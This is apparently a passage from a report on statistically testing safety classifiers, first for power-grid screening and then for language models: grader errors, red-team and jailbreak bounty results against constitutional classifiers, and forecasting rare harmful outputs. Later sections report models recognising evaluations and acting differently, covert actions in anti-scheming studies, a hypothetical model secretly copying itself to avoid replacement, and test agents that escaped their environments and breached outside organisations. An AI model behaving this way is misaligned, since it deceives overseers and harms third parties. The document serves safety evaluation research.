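| Developers retrain the classifier or change its threshold | The test covered a different classifier | Run a new test on fresh cases |
| The network gains a line, power station or large load | The test may contain no similar cases | Simulate all affected cases until a new test is complete |
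| Engineers correct the simulation models | The correct labels may have changed | Relabel the test cases and check β again |
| The share of referred cases rises sharply | The mix of cases has probably shifted | Compare recent states with the test set |
| A recorded disturbance differs from its simulation | The simulator may be wrong for other cases too | Find the faulty model before trusting further labels |

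Hodge and colleagues advise developers to prepare an update strategy along with the monitoring, so that they decide in advance what to do immediately after an alert, how to judge its effects and how to fix the cause. For the grid operator, the immediate response is to return to full simulation or to the strict static limits, which is possible only if it has kept the means to do so. An operator that cut its computing capacity to a single machine because the classifier had reduced the workload would need 95 minutes to check one state. It is most likely to need the fallback in a storm, when lines are out, many cases are unfamiliar and the state may change again within the quarter-hour. The operator should therefore have enough computing capacity for a day when it has to refer every case.

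## Estimating rare failures of language models from small tests

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. The same prompt can therefore produce a thousand harmless responses and then a harmful one. If testers can recognise failures, and neither the model nor its users behave differently because of the test, then the failure rate is an unknown probability like β, and the same arithmetic applies. These assumptions are favourable, since some models can recognise a test, but even under them the numbers are much harder to reach than on the grid.

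### A billion queries a day

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. A model that answered one billion queries a day and failed once in ten million would produce 100 failures a day. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in ten million takes about 30 million sampled responses without a failure. Showing that the model fails at most once a day would take about three billion.

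The grid operator in the example could tolerate a β of 0.001 because a missed alarm does harm only if a fault follows. A language model's harmful response reaches a user at once, so the tolerable failure rate is the number of failures the company accepts per day divided by the number of daily queries.

The company could shrink the test by sampling only the queries that might lead to a failure, just as the operator counts only insecure cases. Suppose that one query in 10,000, or 100,000 a day, asks for something dangerous, and that all failures occur among these queries. A hundred failures a day is then 0.1% of them, and 2,995 such queries without a failure are enough. But this test provides no evidence about the other 999.9 million daily queries. If the model also fails on one in ten million of those, the daily total doubles.

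Checking 30 million responses is harder than generating them. The company generates that many for its users every 43 minutes, but checking them at one minute each would take 250 people a year, so developers usually have another model do the grading.

### Errors in the grader

If the grader catches a share s of the failures and the true failure rate is p, it detects failures at a rate of s × p. A clean result puts a bound on that product, so the number of samples needed to bound p is about

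3 / (s × p)

A grader that misses half the failures therefore doubles the required sample size from 30 million to 60 million, and one that misses 90% raises it to 300 million.

The company also has to measure s. If the grader catches 50 out of 100 known failures, the 95% lower bound on s is about 41%, and the required sample grows to more than 70 million. Either bound could be wrong, so the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90%. The grader may also catch a smaller share of the failures that nobody has found yet. For example, a grader that reliably detects instructions for making a weapon may miss a wrong dose in an otherwise sensible medical answer.

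The opposite error is easier to correct if people check the flagged responses. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 produces 3,000 false flags in 30 million, which one person can review in 50 hours. If nobody reviews them, the measured failure rate will be about one in 10,000, a thousand times the rate the company wants to verify.

False flags also affect how to read the results in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026). The researchers gave five open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without trying to get around the models' safety training. They first took one response per request, choosing the most likely token at each step, and then sampled 10,000 random responses per request. An automated grader scored them all. The last column of the table shows how often the grader would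 have to flag harmless responses to produce the 10,000-sample figure if there were no real failures.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one response each | Requests with at least one in 10,000 | False flags per 100,000 that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 10 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 3 |
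| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 2 |

If the grader wrongly flags responses equally often for every model, the Olmo figure limits its false flags to about two in 100,000. Most of the affected requests in the first three rows must then involve real failures. The flags behind the Olmo figure could all be grader errors. A person could check this by reading the flagged responses. Ruling it out statistically would take about 150,000 harmless responses with no false flags.

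The failure rate also depends on the threshold for counting an output as a failure. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a small model continued a children's story and a classifier scored the result for toxicity. Lowering the threshold for a "toxic" story from 5 to 3 raised the same model's failure rate from 4.4 to 29 in 100,000.

### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a test without failures favours one failure rate over another. The paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a company laboratory. Kaur claims no new mathematics, and the paper's main figures are easy to check.

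Let p_u be an elevated failure rate and p_s an acceptable one. A response is harmless with probability 1 − p_u under the first hypothesis and 1 − p_s under the second. If the trials are independent, n clean responses multiply the odds of the elevated rate against the acceptable one by

[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

Kaur mainly compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. It takes 138 prompts without a failure to halve the odds that the model has the higher rate, and 458 to reduce them to a tenth of their starting value.

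Kaur also gives a figure of 299 prompts, the size of the ordinary no-failure test for a 1% failure rate. Even a model with a 0.5% rate has only a 22% chance of passing that test, so a clean result is unlikely at either rate and reduces the odds of the higher rate by a factor of only 4.5. Starting from even odds, there is still an 18% chance that the model has the 1% rate.

The required numbers depend heavily on the second hypothesis, as the same formula shows for other acceptable rates:

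| Acceptable rate compared with 1% | Clean prompts to halve the odds | Clean prompts to cut the odds to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 77 | 255 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.9% | 687 | 2,281 |

A developer who reports that a clean test "made the elevated rate ten times less likely" should therefore state both rates.

For rare failures, the number of prompts grows in inverse proportion to the rate. With r for the ratio p_s/p_u, the lowest elevated rate at which n clean prompts can halve the odds is approximately

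0.69 / (n × (1 − r))

Kaur assumes that 100,000 prompts is the largest feasible test. With r at one half, the boundary is then about 1.4 in 100,000, and below it even a perfect result can't halve the odds. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for failures this rare. A larger test would lower the boundary, to about 4.6 in 100 million with 30 million samples. But 100,000 prompts is already large by current standards, since the largest of the eight public test suites Kaur examined has 2,100.

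A failure in the test can be weaker evidence than it seems. AdvBench, one of the eight suites, has 520 prompts, so a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times on average. In the comparison of 1% with 0.5%, a clean result on all 520 prompts therefore divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14, and a result with one failure still divides them by about 7. In a comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%, a clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77 and a result with one failure multiplies them by 1.54, so the failure is the stronger evidence.

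The developer should release a model only when the odds that it is unsafe are low enough, given how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it is a hundred times worse and the odds start even, the developer has to cut them to one in a hundred. This takes 915 prompts without a failure for a failure rate of 1%, and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%.

These numbers all depend on the trials being independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that fails on one may fail on the rest, as with contingencies in the same grid state. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between failures within a template, the divisor used for grid cases is 3.4, so 340 prompts count as about 100 independent trials.

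Kaur gives an example of how hard published results can be to interpret. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts had led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and one of the four prompts caused problems in about half of its responses. Four in 328 is therefore the rate per prompt, and the card doesn't give enough information to calculate how often an individual response to a user would be harmful by the same standard.

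The formula also applies to red teaming, in which experts try to provoke failures and adapt their attacks to the results. The whole campaign then counts as a single trial, even if it includes hundreds of prompts. Suppose that a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it provokes no failures, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure in a test comparing a failure rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. A high success rate against unsafe models therefore indicates a good test only if the campaign usually fails against acceptable ones. Developers can measure the success rate against unsafe models by using a model known to be unsafe, but Kaur finds that almost none report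 it.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

Kaur's limits for fixed test suites apply when testers record only whether each response failed. Testers who have access to the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next token can also see how close the model came to failing.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures in a deployment much larger than the test. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows a given behaviour. When the behaviour is producing one fixed sentence of dangerous instructions, they multiply the probabilities the model assigns to the sentence's tokens, so they can measure a chance of one in a million without sampling a million responses. When the behaviour can take many forms, they sample repeatedly and count the responses that show it.

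They then rank the test queries by elicitation probability and look at how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases. If one query in n has an elicitation probability of at least p, and ψ = −log(−log p), their method assumes that for large n

log(1/n) = aψ + b

The method fits the constants a and b to the ten highest values in the test and extends the line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, supports such a line for a broad class of distributions.

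The formula means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n increases tenfold. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds, and the next two values are 2.67 and 1.78. These correspond to forecast probabilities of at least 0.2% for one query in 10,000 and at least 1.7% for one in 100,000.

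For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested 100 to 1,000 of these queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a standard bell-shaped curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-shaped curve.

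Other forecasts were more accurate. The predicted share of queries above a given danger level was off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude, and the predicted chance of at least one failure during deployment was off by 1.3 when the test had 1,000 queries. The method also worked on two-option multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, although a model's answers may not match what it does in a real task.

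The forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the test, and that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues checked the forecast over at most three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion would extend the line over six orders of magnitude, still based on ten points. Suppose one query in a million contains a phrase that reliably defeats the model's safety training. A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of including such a query, and without one, the ten highest values would give no sign that the phrase exists.

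### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center study a more precisely defined problem, which they call low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output will have a certain property, given the model and the exact probability of each input, even if the property is too rare to observe by random sampling.

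Their experiments used very small models, with one, two or four layers. The inputs were strings of tokens drawn independently from eight distributions, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code. The "failure" was a harmless event in which the model ranked a particular token as the most likely to come next. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs through each model to find tokens that ranked first with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

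Two of the methods use importance sampling, as in the search for rare grid instabilities. They sample inputs from an altered distribution favouring tokens that raise the target's score, then weight each success by the input's original probability divided by its altered one. One method adjusts each position in the input separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. The first method was better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

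The other two methods don't need to find any input that causes the failure. They work with the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally before choosing a token. The better method splits each recorded set of activations into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder and counts how many combinations would produce the target. With 65,536 recorded sets, this would yield 4.3 billion combinations. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. The simpler method fits a bell-shaped curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

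Both kinds of importance sampling gave better estimates than the recombination method, and the simple curve was barely better than always guessing the same constant. But Wu and Hilton adjusted all the estimates with a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't know. They still see promise in methods based on activations, because importance sampling fails if the search finds no failing input. For example, finding an input that produces a given cryptographic hash is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

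Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested the same models and found that importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Their alternative is multilevel splitting, which breaks a very unlikely event into a series of moderately unlikely ones:

1. Fit a probability distribution to the model's activations and draw a population of samples from it.
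2. Score each sample by how far the target token is from being the top choice.
3. Set a threshold that only some of the samples pass, discard the rest and replace them with copies of those that passed.
4. Move the copies around at random, guided by the fitted distribution, and reject any move that takes a sample back below the threshold.
5. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target token is the top choice, then multiply the shares that passed at each level.

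If a tenth of the samples pass at each of nine levels, the estimate is one in a billion.

The better method depends on how much overestimates and underestimates each matter. When they counted about equally, splitting did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, recombination did better because it tends to estimate too high. A developer deciding whether to release a model might prefer estimates that tend to be too high, but a large overestimate could lead it to work on the wrong failure.

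Splitting relies on the fitted distribution, particularly far from typical activations, where there is little data. Parulekar and Liu used a distribution that gives extreme values more probability than a bell curve does. In tuning runs, the bell curve's loss was about five times as high. They traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the extremes. The sampler may also reach activations that no real text could produce. They therefore describe the estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified limits on harmful behaviour.

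### Rare responses to one prompt

In these experiments, the inputs were random and the model always output its most likely token. A deployed chatbot's response varies even when the prompt stays the same. Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of a harmful response to a given prompt by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model.

The researchers make an unsafe version of the model by steering, or adding a fixed vector to its activations to make harmful responses more likely. They can have the unsafe model write only the opening of a response and the original model write the rest, and they can mix the two models' token probabilities. They choose these settings using a tenth of the requests. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10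 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead retrain a copy of the model to fail more often. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the method strengthens this penalty when a few samples start to dominate the estimate. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, theirs needs no examples of the failure, but it does need a smooth measure of progress towards it. They tested more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on two models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events, defined by the presence of particular tokens, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling at probabilities below one in ten million, counting the computation used for training. With 128 samples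 per estimate on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error for such events averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

Both methods assume that the altered model fails in all the important ways that the original does. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in plain prose with a probability of one in 100 million, and as computer code with a probability of nine in 100 million. If the altered model often gives them in prose but almost never as code, the estimate will usually be close to one in 100 million, a tenth of the true rate. The samples may still look consistent because the code failures are missing from them.

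Liu and colleagues' weighted-ensemble method estimates the probability of failure without altering the model. It generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to redistribute the computation among them. Suppose it starts with 100 partial responses, each with a weight of 0.01. At the first pause, 98 look harmless and two look as if they might become harmful. The method draws 50 copies at random from each group and divides the group's weight equally among them, so each copy in the suspicious group has a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004. If five of these 50 end in failure and no others do, the estimated probability of failure is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.002.

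The estimate is correct on average even if the grouping is useless, because every token comes from the original model. Good grouping only makes the estimate more precise. Early in a response, when it is hard to tell from the text how the response will turn out, Liu and colleagues group partial responses by the model's activations. Later, they group them by the grader's score.

In the story experiment, they estimated a rate of 1.24 in 100,000 from 14,336 samples per run. The best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by the grader's score throughout was less than half as efficient, and random grouping was worse still. Even for the best version, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the estimate, so a single run could be far off. Applying the same efficiency formula to the spread they report for Angell and colleagues' method gives a relative efficiency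 of 0.6, so it was less efficient than direct sampling. Angell and colleagues found a large gain in tests of bigger models and failures that were mostly more frequent, so the gain evidently doesn't carry over to every task.

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, but the failures there were not rare, with rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. For the disinformation prompt, which had a failure rate of 2.6%, direct sampling with the same 1,024 responses would have had a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points, the same as the spread they report for their method.

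The method is more useful when the definition of failure changes after the test. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 and reused the old samples, the two methods that had concentrated on the original failures underestimated the new failure rate by about 60%. The best weighted-ensemble versions were within about 2%. A company that expects to revise its grading rules could therefore keep its samples and regrade them.

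An estimate for one prompt does not establish a deployment's failure rate. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could alter the rate by several orders of magnitude. For a deployment, the company would have to estimate the rate for many prompts and extrapolate to those it hasn't tried, making the same assumptions about the extremes that Jones and colleagues made in their forecasts.

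### Checking the estimates

Researchers can test these methods only where they have another way to find the true probability, and these reference values are often imprecise. For the rarest tokens in Wu and Hilton's experiments, 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four successes, so the standard error is 48%. Liu and colleagues' reference rate for the story came from about 13 toxic stories in a million, which gives a standard error of roughly 28%. That is too large to show whether a method is accurate to within 1% or 4%, as their comparison might suggest.

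Unreliable reference probabilities can also hide a method's failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a general framework for sampling and studying rare events. Yang and colleagues tested its random-walk approach on events with independently verified probabilities and found no successes for events rarer than about one in 100,000.

For failures that do limited harm, the company can check its estimate after release. If it grades a random 1% of its billion daily responses with a perfect grader, a failure rate of one in ten million will produce about one detected failure a day. Three days with no detected failures would give the company the 30 million clean samples it needed, or six days if the grader overlooks half the failures. At a failure rate of one in ten million, however, users would receive about 300 harmful responses in three days, so this check is unsuitable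 for a failure that must not happen even once. The grid operator can't check its estimate this way, because faults rarely strike insecure cases.

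## Systems and users that respond to the test

The grid operator can treat its test cases and real cases as draws from the same process, because lightning strikes don't depend on how anyone tested the classifier. A company that opens a language model to the public can't make that assumption, because some users search for inputs that make the model fail, and some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

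### Four conditions for using a held-out error rate

A held-out error rate predicts harm in operation under four conditions: testers can define failures in advance, they draw test cases the way cases arise in use, the system behaves the same in testing as in use, and the loss from a single failure has a known limit. Kaur requires enough samples, representative inputs and results that generalise beyond the test's own prompts. These requirements partly overlap with the four conditions but leave out the size of the loss.

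| Condition | Grid screening classifier | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures defined in advance | A simulator applies a fixed rule | Developers revise the definition as they learn what the model can do |
| Cases drawn as in use | Possible, unless an optimiser uses the classifier | Some users look for failing inputs |
| Same behaviour when tested | Yes, since test inputs look like live ones | Some models recognise tests and act differently |
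| Bounded loss per failure | A blackout, at perhaps a billion euros | No agreed limit |

### Failures that nobody can list in advance

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts large AI models with aircraft and nuclear plants, whose engineers can list possible failures by working through a specification. Developers train a large model on a broad objective, such as predicting the next token, and find out afterwards what it can do. A test covers only the failures that someone had thought of by then. When a company builds a product on another company's model, the supplier may also update the model without notice, so the version in use may no longer be the one that was tested.

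What counts as a failure can depend on facts outside the conversation, even when the kind of failure is familiar. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tries to block requests for code that exploits a software flaw, although security professionals write such code every day. Anthropic says the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, which a classifier usually can't determine from the text alone.

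Anthropic has also drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards. The scale measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. For example, Log4Shell, a serious software flaw, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have rated high. The same output today rates zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A test set with fixed labels would therefore go out of date even if the model never changed.

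Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in 2026, has led to disputes over what counts as a safeguard failure. After someone reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic replied that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, but it retrained the classifier to block the technique. In another case, an AI researcher claimed to have jailbroken the model. A company spokesperson told SecurityWeek that coaxing a model to continue after a refusal doesn't count as a jailbreak unless the user also gets past the separate classifiers and receives meaningful help with something highly dangerous. This definition is reasonable, but a failure count means little if the company can settle the definition after seeing the case.

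### When one failure can outweigh all the others

Suppose a company handles N queries a year, and failures of type j occur with probability pⱼ per query and cost Lⱼ each. Its expected annual loss is

N × Σ pⱼLⱼ

The company from the previous section handles a billion queries a day and fails on one in ten million, which makes 36,500 failures a year. At an invented cost of 1,000 euros each, these failures cost 36.5 million euros a year. If one in a million of them helped somebody cause a disaster that costs a trillion euros, such a disaster would happen about once in 27 years. This would add 36.5 billion euros to the expected annual loss, a thousand times the cost of all the other failures together.

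The overall failure rate is the same in both versions, so a test that measures only that rate can't distinguish them. The disastrous failures occur once in ten trillion queries. Showing that they are no more frequent than that would take 30 trillion responses without one, which is 82 years of the company's traffic.

The company could calculate a worst case by assuming that every failure costs a trillion euros. The expected loss would then be 36,500 trillion euros a year, several hundred times the world's annual output, so this bound is useless. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that the usual way of calculating risk, multiplying probability by severity, breaks down if a failure could end in human extinction. The severity would appear to be infinite, and so would the risk, however small the probability. A safeguard that made the disaster a thousand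 times less likely would leave the calculated risk unchanged, so nobody could use expected loss to choose between safeguards.

Developers can respond by accepting many more false alarms. Under the rule from the grid example, if helping with a dangerous request does on average a million times as much harm as a needless refusal, the classifier should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. Blocked queries went to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch.

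In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these switches by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic also checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. The announcement gives no miss rate, so readers can't tell whether the new version misses more dangerous requests than the old one did.

### People who search for failures

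An early experiment at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, shows how much a classifier's held-out error rate can differ from its error rate under attack. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model continue stories and trained a classifier to reject any continuation in which somebody got hurt. On ordinary story prompts, the classifier reduced the share of continuations with injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%, close to the lowest rate they could measure.

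Contractors then tried to write passages in which someone was injured but which the classifier would accept. Each success took them 13 minutes with a tool that suggested edits and 20 minutes without it. At a failure rate of 0.003%, someone reading randomly chosen accepted continuations at one every ten seconds would need about 93 hours to find an injury. Contractors using the tool were more than 400 times as fast.

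Ziegler and colleagues added many of the failing passages the contractors had found to the training data. The time contractors needed to find a failure then rose to 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without, while performance on ordinary prompts stayed the same. The held-out error rate therefore reflected neither the original weakness nor the improvement. The models were small by today's standards, but the reason for the gap is general. A person looking for a failing passage, like an optimiser attacking a grid classifier, keeps searching until a mistake turns up.

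Anthropic has published tests of this kind on classifiers that guard its commercial models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check users' inputs and another to check the model's output as it appears. Language models generated the training data by following written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The researchers mainly aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all questions in a field. Someone without expertise needs reliable answers to many questions to build a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only once is much less useful.

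For the first test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to extract answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, this version of the classifiers refused too many harmless requests to be commercially usable.

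A programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had detected harmful content, which made one report look at first like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had worked correctly, so a held-out test of the classifier alone couldn't have revealed the problem.

A later version allowed 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written attacks to succeed, compared with 86% without classifiers. The standard error of the 4.4% figure is only 0.2 percentage points. But this is the success rate for a single attempt with an attack from that collection, and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

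Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public test of a guarded model. The 339 participants had about 300,000 conversations and spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

This is consistent with the first test, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. Of the 405 people invited to that test, 183 took an active part. If they were a random sample of potential attackers, their failure would put a 95% upper bound of 1.6% on the share of attackers able to find one. The second test's rate of one in 339 is 0.3%, well below that bound. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different classifiers and questions. The share of attackers who can succeed is also the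 wrong quantity to bound, because one of them can publish the method and everyone else can copy it.

The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although normally it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed the weakness. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of all results.

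### What later revisions achieved

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, traced some of the remaining failures to the separation of the two classifiers, since an output can look harmless without the request that prompted it. They replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange, then reduced the compute required by screening in two stages. In the final version, a probe that uses very little compute reads the guarded model's internal activations and sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier.

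An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
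| Two-stage screening | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. Even if the final version were as vulnerable per query as the first, there would be a 15% chance of finding so few of the 14 vulnerabilities in it. This calculation also treats queries as independent, when one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea. The researchers changed the questions, the rewards and the guarded model between tests.

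The hours an attack takes may be a more useful measure than a rate per query. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and the only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. That would deter a curious amateur but not a well-funded group. The time also depends on who is attacking. No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the version of the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic accepts that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

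The refusal rate is much easier to measure, because ordinary users aren't trying to raise it. Sharma and colleagues' improved classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version silently on a month of real traffic, where it would have refused 0.05% of queries. For the company with a billion queries a day, that would be 500,000 refusals daily, most of them presumably of harmless requests.

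### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect sample of users' requests would mislead testers if the model handled the same request differently in a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured whether models can distinguish tests from real use. They showed models 1,000 transcripts of both kinds, drawn from 61 datasets, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a human comparison group reached 92%. Both models and people identified tests more accurately when the transcript showed an agent using tools to carry out a task.

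*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In the study, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models to reason about a set of rules against covert action before responding. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and experiments showed that covert actions were rarer when it did than when it didn't. The researchers couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

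According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research stopped its assessment of the model in early 2026 because the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo had seen no blatant misbehaviour in preliminary tests.

Larger tests don't remove this doubt. Suppose an assessor starts with a 60% probability that the model is safe, a 35% probability that it fails on 1% of prompts whether or not it is being tested, and a 5% probability that it behaves well only in tests. A thousand clean responses would almost rule out the second possibility, but they are equally likely under the other two. Those two keep their ratio of 60 to 5, so the probability that the model behaves well only in tests rises from 5% to 7.7%. A million clean responses would leave it at 7.7%. Kaur makes the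 same point in terms of information, arguing that if a model adopts one policy for all tests, every result reflects that policy, so combining results can't reveal more than the policy itself does.

A model that recognises only some tests is, in principle, less of a problem than one that recognises them all. If it recognised nine tests in ten and behaved normally in the tenth, testers would need ten times as many samples. But they would have to know how often it recognises tests, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Developers can make tests more realistic by replaying real conversations, but those contain few of the rare opportunities for serious harm that testers most want to study. Constructing such opportunities artificially makes the test easier to recognise.

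### Agents outside the tested scenarios

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) object to the common practice of describing a situation to a model and asking what it would do. One of their example prompts states that the model's developer will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent would have to work out the same facts from emails, chat messages and file listings, mostly about other matters, and nobody would present copying as an option.

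The two settings differ in their inputs, available actions, interaction with the surroundings and internal processing. A questionnaire answer predicts the agent's behaviour only if none of these differences matters. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence is preliminary and that the question remains open. But it seems to be up to whoever uses the questionnaire to show that its answers predict behaviour, just as a grid operator would have to show that a classifier tested on one network works on another.

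In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed agent failures that no such questionnaire would have measured. The company admitted that agents had escaped their test environments and breached outside organisations (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the breaches to misconfigured tests going back to April.

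A test of hacking skill normally records whether the agent broke into its assigned target. The success rate on assigned targets doesn't measure how often the agent breaks into somebody else's network, which is a different failure. A count of three breached organisations isn't enough to calculate that rate without the number of test runs in which a breach was possible. The incidents do show that testers can be wrong about the limits of their own test, so a test can cause the harm it was supposed to measure.

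### Safety cases for frontier AI

If an error rate can't support a decision on its own, developers need a way to combine it with other evidence. Several have turned to the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Feakins and colleagues, the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

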